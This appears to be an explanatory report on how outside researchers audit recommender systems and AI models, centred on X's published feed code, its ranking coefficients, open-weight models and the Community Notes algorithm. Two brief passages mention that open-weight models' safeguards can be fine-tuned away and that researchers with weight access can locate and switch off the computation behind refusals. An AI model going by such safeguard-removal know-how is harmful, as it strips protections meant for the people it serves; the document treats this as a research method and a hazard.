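# What outside researchers have discovered from released code, open model weights and donated data

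## What do companies release, and what is an independent audit?

Outside researchers study commercial recommender systems and AI models in three main ways: they read source code that companies publish, download and test model weights, and collect data that users donate. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. In data donation, users voluntarily give researchers their own platform records through a data export or a browser extension.

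An independent audit is an examination by people whom the audited company neither employs nor directs, and who can publish what they find. A company's own auditors start with far more information, since they can read the design documents, check the live settings and question the engineers. Outsiders normally see only the system's outputs. What else they can establish depends on which parts of the system they can access.

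### How a recommender system works

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its recommender's code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced that code from the finished feed back to its sources. When a user opens the main feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to have each of fifteen kinds of reaction to each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost.

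Next the software turns the predictions into a single score. It multiplies each probability by a ranking coefficient, a number set by the platform that fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = c(like) × p(like) + c(reply) × p(reply) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A more provocative post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and ranks above it. If the platform makes a reply count only 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.13 and the order flips, even though users behave as before. Further multipliers can then raise or lower a score, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.

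Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. Some filters run before scoring and some after. Finally, the software assembles the feed and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recombines those numbers using the model's weights, and a mechanism known as attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for the tokens before it. The last layer produces one score, z, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

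probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The weights come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Developers then refine the resulting base model in post-training, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

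A product such as ChatGPT contains more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which can include several models, a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Companies also usually put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's messages.

### The material, and how it becomes public

Because these systems have separate parts, a company can publish one and withhold the rest. It can release a recommender's code without the ranking coefficients, or release both without the model that makes the predictions. For language models, a company can also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can answer only some questions with each kind of material.

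| Material | What outsiders can learn from it | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which steps the software can take, and in what order | Whether the production system, the version serving real users, runs the same code |
| Settings, such as ranking coefficients | How much each predicted action counts | How the model arrives at its predictions |
| Model weights | How the model responds to any input, and which internal computations lead there | Which training examples produced that behaviour, and what the surrounding product adds or blocks |
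| Training data | Whether a given text was there for the model to learn from | What the model in fact learned from it |
| Checkpoints | When in training an ability or a bias appeared | What caused it, unless the data and their order are public too |
| System prompts | What the company tells the model to do | Whether the model complies |
| User records | What particular people saw, asked or received | Why the system chose it, and what everyone else saw |

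What a company releases also depends on whether disclosure is voluntary or required by law. X released its code voluntarily, so it decided what to include and when to update it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to assess risks to society. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in the provision on researcher access that would exclude it.

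Some material becomes public without the company releasing it. In September 2026 someone posted online the files of a virtual machine belonging to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Bekavac and Mayer point to a list in those files labelled "safety blocklist", which includes the addresses of *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. Such files can be revealing, but they come without documentation, and nobody vouches that the copy is complete. Model weights could also be leaked or stolen, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights.

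### Open-weight and fully open models

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. The more exact term is "open-weight", because anyone can download the weights but usually not the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Bengio and colleagues use "fully open" a little differently, for models whose weights, data and code carry no restrictions on use.

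There are many levels of access between a closed model and an open one. Google's Flamingo, which outsiders cannot use at all, is at the closed end of the scale that Bengio and colleagues set out. Other companies let people use a model through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing its weights. DeepSeek's R1 is available for download. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with its data and code as well, under a licence that limits how people may use it. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come without their training code.

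Full openness is rare among prominent models. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the best known, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this standard. One Swiss model goes further than these. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

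The missing data limit what an auditor can find out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list the checks that weights make possible, such as testing a developer's claims against the model's actual behaviour, but concede that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training. A researcher can therefore show that an open-weight model has some bias and still be unable to tell where it came from.

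Release is also permanent, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. This is a hazard, since anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the altered model. It also helps research, because two teams working years apart can test exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a model on its own servers at any time.

### Kinds of access and kinds of audit

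Auditors distinguish two levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal computations and alter the model. For example, a researcher with black-box access can show that a chatbot refuses a certain request, but needs white-box access to look for the internal computation behind the refusal, switch it off and see whether the refusals stop.

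Some cases fit neither description. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API changes it without seeing its weights. Someone reading X's code can follow the program's steps but can't inspect the model that makes the predictions. Structured access also falls between public download and no access. Approved outsiders use a system under controls while the company keeps the weights and data.

For online platforms, Bekavac and Mayer use a list of five audit methods drawn up by the researcher Jack Bandy:

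- In a code audit, researchers read the source code. They learn which mechanisms exist, though often not how strongly each one acts.
- In a direct scrape, a program collects what a platform displays, such as search results. It can gather a great deal quickly but misses most of what the platform tailors to individuals.
- In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run test accounts that imitate users. They can make two accounts identical except for one trait and compare what each receives, but a scripted account is a crude stand-in for a person.
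- A carrier-puppet audit also uses test accounts, except that their actions affect the live system and can reach real users.
- In a crowdsourced audit, real people supply the evidence. Data donation belongs here. The feeds are genuine, but the people who volunteer may differ from those who do not.

Bandy's list concerns platforms. With open-weight models, researchers can also run the model themselves. They control every input, can repeat a test thousands of times and need nobody's permission to publish. But Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so some university departments are better able to study them than others, even though the download is free.

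Most platform audits examine systems from the outside. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a systematic review, covered 176 academic audits of public-facing systems such as social media, search engines and online shops. According to Bekavac and Mayer, only one of the 176 inspected source code directly. That study, by Weber and Kosterich, examined how filtering and sorting routines in 59 open-source mobile news apps embody editorial decisions. The count excludes the large body of work on the internals of open-weight language models, which researchers routinely inspect directly because they can download the weights.

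Output-based methods are attractive because they examine the system people actually use. However, Bekavac and Mayer note that these methods can show *that* a system behaves in a certain way but not *why*. Code has roughly the opposite problem, at least when the release is partial, because researchers can see the mechanism but not its effect on users.

### Open weights at the end of 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered its release on the model-hosting site Hugging Face in November. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights, as does Mistral in France. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and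 seven of those eight were Chinese.

American companies are releasing more open-weight models too. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, or weights, and can run on a high-end desktop computer. Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep the weights of their leading models private.

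*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

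Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index to estimate an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in October for hacking skills alone. The lag also seems to depend on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

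Amazon's own results show a similar split. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's unpublished set of very long tasks, the best open-weight model, Amazon's own Ergo, scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon was testing its own model, but it had no reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead. The best open-weight model an auditor can study is therefore close to the frontier on some tasks and far behind it on others. The gap with companies' internal models may be even larger because, as Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

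## What has reading X's recommender code revealed?

X published code for its main feed, called For You, in five large releases between March 2023 and August 2026. The 2023 and 2025 releases cover one system, and the 2026 releases cover a rewritten version. Outside readers found features X had not announced, such as counters that tracked posts by its owner, Elon Musk. They also found many mechanisms whose strength they could not measure, because X had left out the numbers or models that control them.

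### March 2023: counters, paid boosts and a missing formula

On 31 March 2023 X, then still Twitter, published much of its recommender's code on GitHub. Musk promised that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the code was fake, but found it heavily redacted. Twitter had left out the trained models, many of their settings and the data.

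One part of the code labelled each post by whether its author was Musk, a "power user", or on a list of prominent Democrats or Republicans. Twitter counted how often it showed posts from each group and sent the counts to its experimentation platform, where engineers compare a proposed change with the existing feed before launching it.

Counting posts does not change their scores, but Messing worried that the counts could influence which changes Twitter launched. Engineers might drop a change that made Musk's posts less visible, or a safety feature that caught more misinformation from one party than from the other. Nobody can tell from the code whether they ever did. Twitter deleted the counting code the next day, but GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, so anyone could still read it.

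The released code also boosted paying accounts. Twitter had advertised that subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid tier, would get priority for their replies, but the code boosted their ordinary posts too. It multiplied a subscriber's score by four for viewers who followed the account and by two for viewers who did not. Bekavac and Mayer later found that paying accounts could also skip a condition in the 2023 code, which normally showed a post to strangers only if someone in their network had liked it or followed its author.

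Quadrupling a post's score does not necessarily quadruple its audience, because the score only determines the post's rank, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Quadrupling the score changes nothing if the post already ranks first, while a small boost can lift a post past a hundred others that scored slightly higher. Users' reactions then affect how the software treats the post later. Quadrupling the score could therefore increase a post's reach less than twofold or more than fourfold, and only Twitter could know by how much, if it had run the experiment.

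Narayanan considered the engagement formula, the list of ranking coefficients, the most important thing Twitter disclosed. Twitter changed the coefficients too often to store them with the code, so it had to publish them in a separate file. Someone with only the code would have known that replies count, but not how much. From the formula, Narayanan could tell that Twitter did not reward a post merely because users lingered over it, and that a predicted "not interested" click counted heavily against the post.

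Accounts of that formula differ on how much a reply counts. Messing wrote that a reply was worth 27 reposts. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a later reading of the code, lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. Both accounts may be right, but about different versions of the file. Messing also reported that a like counted half as much as a repost, and that a reply to which the author responded counted as much as 75 reposts. Those ratios match the later list, so only the figure for a plain reply differs. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release, so the company probably halved that coefficient from 27 to 13.5.

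Some early readers drew conclusions that the code did not support. Reports spread that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the code to Spaces, an audio chat product. Others announced that they had found the ranking coefficients, but they were looking at search software that only helped gather candidate posts.

### September 2025: an audit that started from the feed

Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public copy received only two substantial updates in the next two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195 in a single batch. It connected Grok, X's language model, to moderation and ranking.

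The repository, meaning the whole archive of files, now held about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer devised a method for auditing it without reading everything. They call it a backwards walk, and it has five steps:

1. They listed the features that X's help pages and staff described as live or new, such as Grok and paid verification. They used these statements only to decide what to inspect.
2. They opened the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each feature.
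3. They checked reachability, which means whether the feed's software ever calls the component, and set aside anything it does not.
4. They traced each signal back until they either found its origin in the repository or reached something that X had not released.
5. They graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded every missing piece as a dead end.

Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and follow references between files, then checked every claim themselves against one archived version of the code. Their grades have four classes:

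| Class | What an auditor can see | Example in X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers X uses in production | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III. Interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
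| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal list of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into feeds |

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced one candidate, a reply from a paying account the viewer did not follow, through the system.

The software first gathers the reply from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. X's settings determine which sources run, and several sources query search indexes that are not in the release. The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate and new to the viewer. These rules are in class I, so an auditor can state them exactly.

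Next the software attaches three pieces of information to the reply: whether its author pays for verification, how well it matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, what labels Grok has given it. X did not publish the services that supply this information, or the ranking model, called Navi, that predicts the viewer's reactions.

The code contains 30 ranking coefficients for combining those predictions, all set to zero by default. With these defaults every post would score zero, so the production system must use different values.

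After that, the reply's score is multiplied by 0.75 twice by default, once because the viewer does not follow the author and once because it is a reply. This leaves 0.5625 of the score. Four filters, if switched on, can still remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Otherwise, it appears in the feed.

The auditors could therefore reconstruct the age limit completely but very little of the ranking. This makes favouritism hard to investigate, because most accusations of it concern ranking.

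### Thirteen dead ends, and 36 that only looked like them

Bekavac and Mayer counted thirteen dead ends on the path that leads to the live feed. They fall into seven groups:

| What X left out | Dead ends | What outsiders therefore cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking models, Navi and an alternative called Phoenix | 2 | How the models score a post, and whether paying raises the score |
| Services and settings behind interest matching and account reputation | 2 | How much either one affects ranking |
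| Grok's prompts, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | What earns a post the label "spam" or "low quality" |
| The selection of evergreen posts and videos | 2 | Who or what decides that some content deserves extra routes into feeds |
| The source of the verification badges other than the blue one | 1 | How X assigns them |
| The product behind a video carousel in the feed | 1 | Which rules apply to those videos |
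| The coefficients' real values and the main on/off switches | 2 | Which behaviour X rewards, and which components run at all |

The 2025 update left three old pipelines in the repository, although nothing in the new feed calls them. Those pipelines depend on 36 settings that the 2025 code does not define. Bekavac and Mayer also found all 36, with default values, in the July 2023 version. The settings include the paying accounts' exemption, the 17 coefficients of the old ranking model and filters against links to competitors' sites.

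In 2023, Messing noticed that Twitter appeared to remove competitors' links from some recommendations. The 2025 repository still contains such a filter, but the new feed never runs it. Someone who found the filter by searching the code might report that X was suppressing its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer concede that they would have reported findings of this kind without the reachability check.

The check also showed that the fourfold and twofold boosts paying accounts got in 2023 are gone from the code that runs in 2025. The software still passes an author's paid status to Navi, which can use it to raise or lower the score. A separate service that puts paying accounts first by default still supplies X's push notifications. So the code shows that payment can affect visibility, but it no longer includes a multiplier that shows by how much, as it did in 2023.

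### The political label

In the 2025 system, Grok can attach thirteen annotations to each post, including one for the post's political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is for metrics only and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer looked for any filter, multiplier or model input that used the label and found none, so the published code is consistent with the comment.

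X can still record the label. For each request, the software can count the left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and outsiders do not know whether X has switched it on. Over time, such records could reveal much about a person's political interests, and European data-protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions. The auditors could not tell whether any unpublished system, such as one for advertising, reads the logs.

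The 2023 counters had a similar purpose, but they relied on fixed lists of prominent accounts. Twitter removed them as soon as readers noticed them. By 2025 the code again contained political counters, and their scope was much wider because Grok can classify posts by anyone.

The release doesn't define "left", "right" or "slop", which are among the labels Grok assigns. The 2023 code included the design of at least one moderation model, so a researcher who later gained access to the model could have studied how it classified content. To study Grok's labels, the researcher would also need the prompts. Even with those, a language model may label the same post differently on a second attempt. X stores and reuses each label, so the researcher would also need the stored labels to know what had affected the feed.

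All of this applies to the September 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the repository that X opened in January 2026, because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older one. They could not observe the production system, so they do not claim to know which parts of the code were active.

### January and May 2026: a simpler system built around one model

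On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of the algorithm within a week and to do so again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The release came on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026), and the next large release came in May.

The new system was much simpler. X had removed nearly all of its hand-written rules, as AlternativeTo reported in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. It replaced them with Phoenix, a model that was included in the 2025 code but switched off by default. The new Phoenix uses the same kind of neural network as Grok. In the official guide, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), xAI claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

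Phoenix works in two steps. It first looks for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. To do this, it converts the viewer's recent activity into a list of numbers, does the same for every available post, and picks the posts whose numbers match best. It then predicts the viewer's reactions to each candidate, as Navi did in the older system. The candidates cannot influence one another in this step, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch.

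This design is easier to understand, but it leaves less for a code auditor to find. An auditor can see a rule in the code that doubles the score of paying accounts, but a preference for some kind of post that a model has learned from users' behaviour is in the model's weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expressed doubt that the release would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear.

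X also withheld the ranking coefficients, citing security. The scoring function, which skills.sh reproduces, has a named coefficient for each action but no values. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) did not think the release offered transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

On 15 May X added a small, pre-trained version of Phoenix, with two layers and a download size of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders could now run the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them, without training their own model. They could, for instance, give the model two invented viewing histories and compare the results. This would show how the design can behave, but the full-sized model may have learned different preferences. The coefficients were still missing. In *X published the real rules of reach*, the marketing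 agency Foreground Digital (2026) contrasted the May version, which showed how X had built the system, with the August version, which added the settings.

### August 2026: the coefficients

On 13 August 2026, X published the coefficients and the rules that determine whether a post may appear. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach.

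Three accounts of the file give the same main values, apart from rounding: JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, Foreground Digital's guide, and an analysis by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, which Social Media Today summarised. Several actions also appear in the 2023 formula. The older negative values below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

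| Predicted action | Coefficient in 2023 | Coefficient in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" or similar feedback | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The largest positive coefficient in 2026 is 20, for copying a post's link. Time spent on a post, which the 2023 formula did not include, now counts 0.004 per second.

The coefficients in the table reflect how often people do each thing as well as what X values, according to a comment in the file. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability is nearly always tiny and needs a large coefficient to make any difference. The 2023 and 2026 coefficients also multiply the predictions of different models, so the smaller coefficient for replies in 2026 could mean that X wants fewer of them or that the new model predicts higher probabilities.

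A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose Phoenix gives one viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. These probabilities are invented, and the example ignores all other actions. The score is:

(0.04 × 0.5) + (0.004 × 5) + (0.001 × 20) + (0.00002 × −234)
= 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.0047
≈ 0.055

If the viewer does not follow the author, the software multiplies the result by 0.75, giving about 0.041. The like, the reply and the copied link each contribute 0.02, even though the coefficient for a copied link is forty times the coefficient for a like.

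Many people misunderstood the coefficient for reports. On the day of the release, Malk warned in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post". People also spread the more specific claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing the size of the coefficient for reports (234) by the coefficient for likes (0.5).

JOPR explains the error. The formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not a count of likes or reports, so somebody else's report does not subtract 234 from the score. For the score in the example to fall to zero, the model would have to raise its estimate for this viewer roughly thirteenfold, from 0.002% to about 0.026%, and one report from a stranger would be unlikely to cause that. JOPR does not conclude that organised mass reporting is harmless, because reports may still affect moderation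 or the model's later training.

Outsiders can also use the released numbers to check what X's staff have said. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the system had been showing people more of the posts that drew angry replies. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier said X had countered this by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". In the August code, X adds 15 to the reply coefficient when two people follow each other and the post is neither a reply nor a repost. This raises the coefficient from 5 to 20, a boost of 4x rather than 15x. Bier may have been speaking loosely or describing an earlier version.

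The fourfold figure applies only to the reply part of the score. If the author and viewer in the example follow each other, the reply contributes 0.08 instead of 0.02, and the total roughly doubles, from 0.055 to about 0.115. A mutual follower's post gains much less if the viewer is unlikely to reply.

### Adjustments and visibility rules in the August code

The weighted sum is not the final score. JOPR traced several adjustments that follow it:

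- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the software squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44% and a fourth 34%. The figure never falls below 25%.
- The software can lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth place in the feed. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
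- The 0.75 factor applies to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and also to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.

X then applies a separate set of rules to determine whether to show each post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow go through 26 additional checks. Some of these use spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch some legitimate posts. As a result, a post can disappear from the feeds of people who don't follow the account while remaining visible to followers.

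This finding bears on the old complaint of "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly reduces someone's reach. Users who suspected it often had little evidence beyond their own view counts. The August code shows one way this can happen without anyone singling out the author. It doesn't show whether it happened to a given user, but X released a tool for that at the same time. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has attached labels to their account or posts. In September, X began telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

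No one has yet examined the August code the way Bekavac and Mayer examined its predecessor. JOPR's author followed the main path through the repository with the help of AI, Foreground Digital looked for marketing advice, and Dickerson focused on what users should post. None of them catalogued the missing parts. Their agreement on the coefficients is good evidence of what the file contains, but a systematic audit might well find further dead ends, or code that nothing calls.

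### Pretence or guide?

Since the first release, critics have accused X of making a show of transparency. One told Fortune (2023) that the release was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Messing was also sceptical, noting that Twitter was pricing researchers out of its data as it released the code. Bekavac and Mayer accept that the 2025 release does not reveal what X's recommender does, but argue that it shows auditors where to look.

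The critics are right if the releases are judged against Musk's 2023 promise. Outsiders cannot use any of them to predict with reasonable accuracy what a given person will see, because that depends on the full-sized model and the person's own history. Narayanan thought this was unavoidable, since publishing the trained models and the data behind them would violate users' privacy. Narayanan therefore attached more importance to the settings, which a platform can publish without releasing any code.

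The releases are useful mainly because they let auditors ask more precise questions. Before anyone had read the code, a researcher could ask X whether it favours paying accounts, and X could give a vague answer. Bekavac and Mayer can now propose a specific test, in which X scores matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and then off. For the political label, they would request the production setting of the logging switch and a list of the systems that read the logs. They suggest that vetted researchers make such requests under the Digital Services Act.

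American and European law protect platforms from some liability for what users post, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions. If so, an audit that traced a harm to a paid boost or a ranking coefficient would be more useful in a legal dispute than one that showed only that the harm occurred.

The accusation that X was only pretending to be transparent fits its January 2026 release better than its August one. In January, X published a formula without its coefficients, citing security. The concern has some merit because spammers can use published rules to evade detection, and marketers began writing guides to the coefficients within days of their release. But X published the same kind of coefficients less than seven months later, so it evidently decided the risk was acceptable. Narayanan had argued in 2023 that platforms should respond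 to manipulation by detecting it and by making their recommenders harder to game.

The August release also included the values of the coefficients, which Bekavac and Mayer had found missing from the older system. Their other requests are for Grok's prompts and error rates, a list of the code that the live feed uses, and public versions that X updates in step with production. Without matching versions, an auditor who finds a boost in the code cannot tell when, or whether, it affected real users.

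## What can outsiders find when code is published with its data?

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteer contributors write short notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone can see. X publishes the algorithm's code together with the notes and ratings it runs on, so outsiders can run the code themselves, compare the results with what X displayed, and change one part to see how the results differ. By contrast, they can mostly only read the code for X's feed, because X keeps the full ranking model and its users' records private.

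Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. X offers the code and data on its help page "so anyone can audit, analyze or suggest improvements". Both were still public in September 2026, when *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from X's Community Notes team, described the system. The download includes the text of each note, a history of its status, and every rating with its time and the rater's pseudonym.

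### How the algorithm chooses notes

Until 28 February 2022 the platform used a form of majority rule, showing a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). A large group of like-minded raters could get a note shown without support from anyone else. The platform then switched to a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

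The software first turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then models every rating as a sum of four terms, which Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) set out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general average, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
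- i(u) is the leniency of this particular rater.
- i(n) is the helpfulness of this particular note.
- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they differ.

The software uses only the ratings, with no data on anyone's politics. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible. If two groups of raters regularly approve of different notes, their viewpoints end up with opposite signs. The calculation also penalises large values, five times more heavily for the first three terms than for the viewpoints. As a result, the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and the rest to the note's helpfulness.

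X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, according to Bertani and colleagues. The software ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to Miller and colleagues.

In an example with invented numbers, 28 people rate two notes. Twenty-four have a viewpoint of +1 and four have −1. The general average is 0.2, everyone's leniency is zero, and the example leaves out the penalties.

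| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger group | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller group | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 86% | 75% |
| Result under the old majority rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Helpfulness, i(n) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Result under the bridging algorithm | Not shown | Shown |

Note A has more support than note B, but all of it comes from the larger group. Its average rating is 1 in that group and 0 in the smaller one, so the model must satisfy 0.2 + i(n) + f(n) = 1 and 0.2 + i(n) − f(n) = 0. This gives a helpfulness, i(n), of 0.30 and a viewpoint, f(n), of 0.50. Note B averages 0.75 in both groups, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.55.

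### Re-running the algorithm across countries

X developed this model in the United States, where a single left–right line describes online politics fairly well. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested whether it also works elsewhere. They fitted the model to 1.45 million notes and 133 million ratings from around the world, then compared their version's results with X's decisions. Given one note that X had rated helpful and one that it had not, their version gave the first a higher helpfulness score 92% of the time.

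To find out what the viewpoint numbers represent, the researchers needed a separate measure of politics, which they based on the members of parliament each account follows. They used it to place people whose posts had received notes on a political scale. In the United States, 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative viewpoint number, and almost 95% of those on posts by Democrats had a positive one. The viewpoint numbers also reflected the main political divide in the other twelve countries studied. In Japan and Brazil, this divide was partly about trust in elites and institutions.

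The algorithm therefore does what X designed it to do. The drawback is that notes on divisive subjects rarely win support from both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
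| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Worse notes during elections could explain some of the gap, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the notes that failed were accurate. But if one side rejected an accurate note, and propaganda received the same ratings, the formula would give both the same low score.

### Most notes never appear, and the rest often come late

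Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12% of all notes calling a post misleading became visible and 3% were judged "not helpful". The other 85% never got a clear result. In early 2025, the median successful note passed the threshold 4 hours 47 minutes after its author submitted it, but 15 hours 17 minutes after the original post. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone writes the note.

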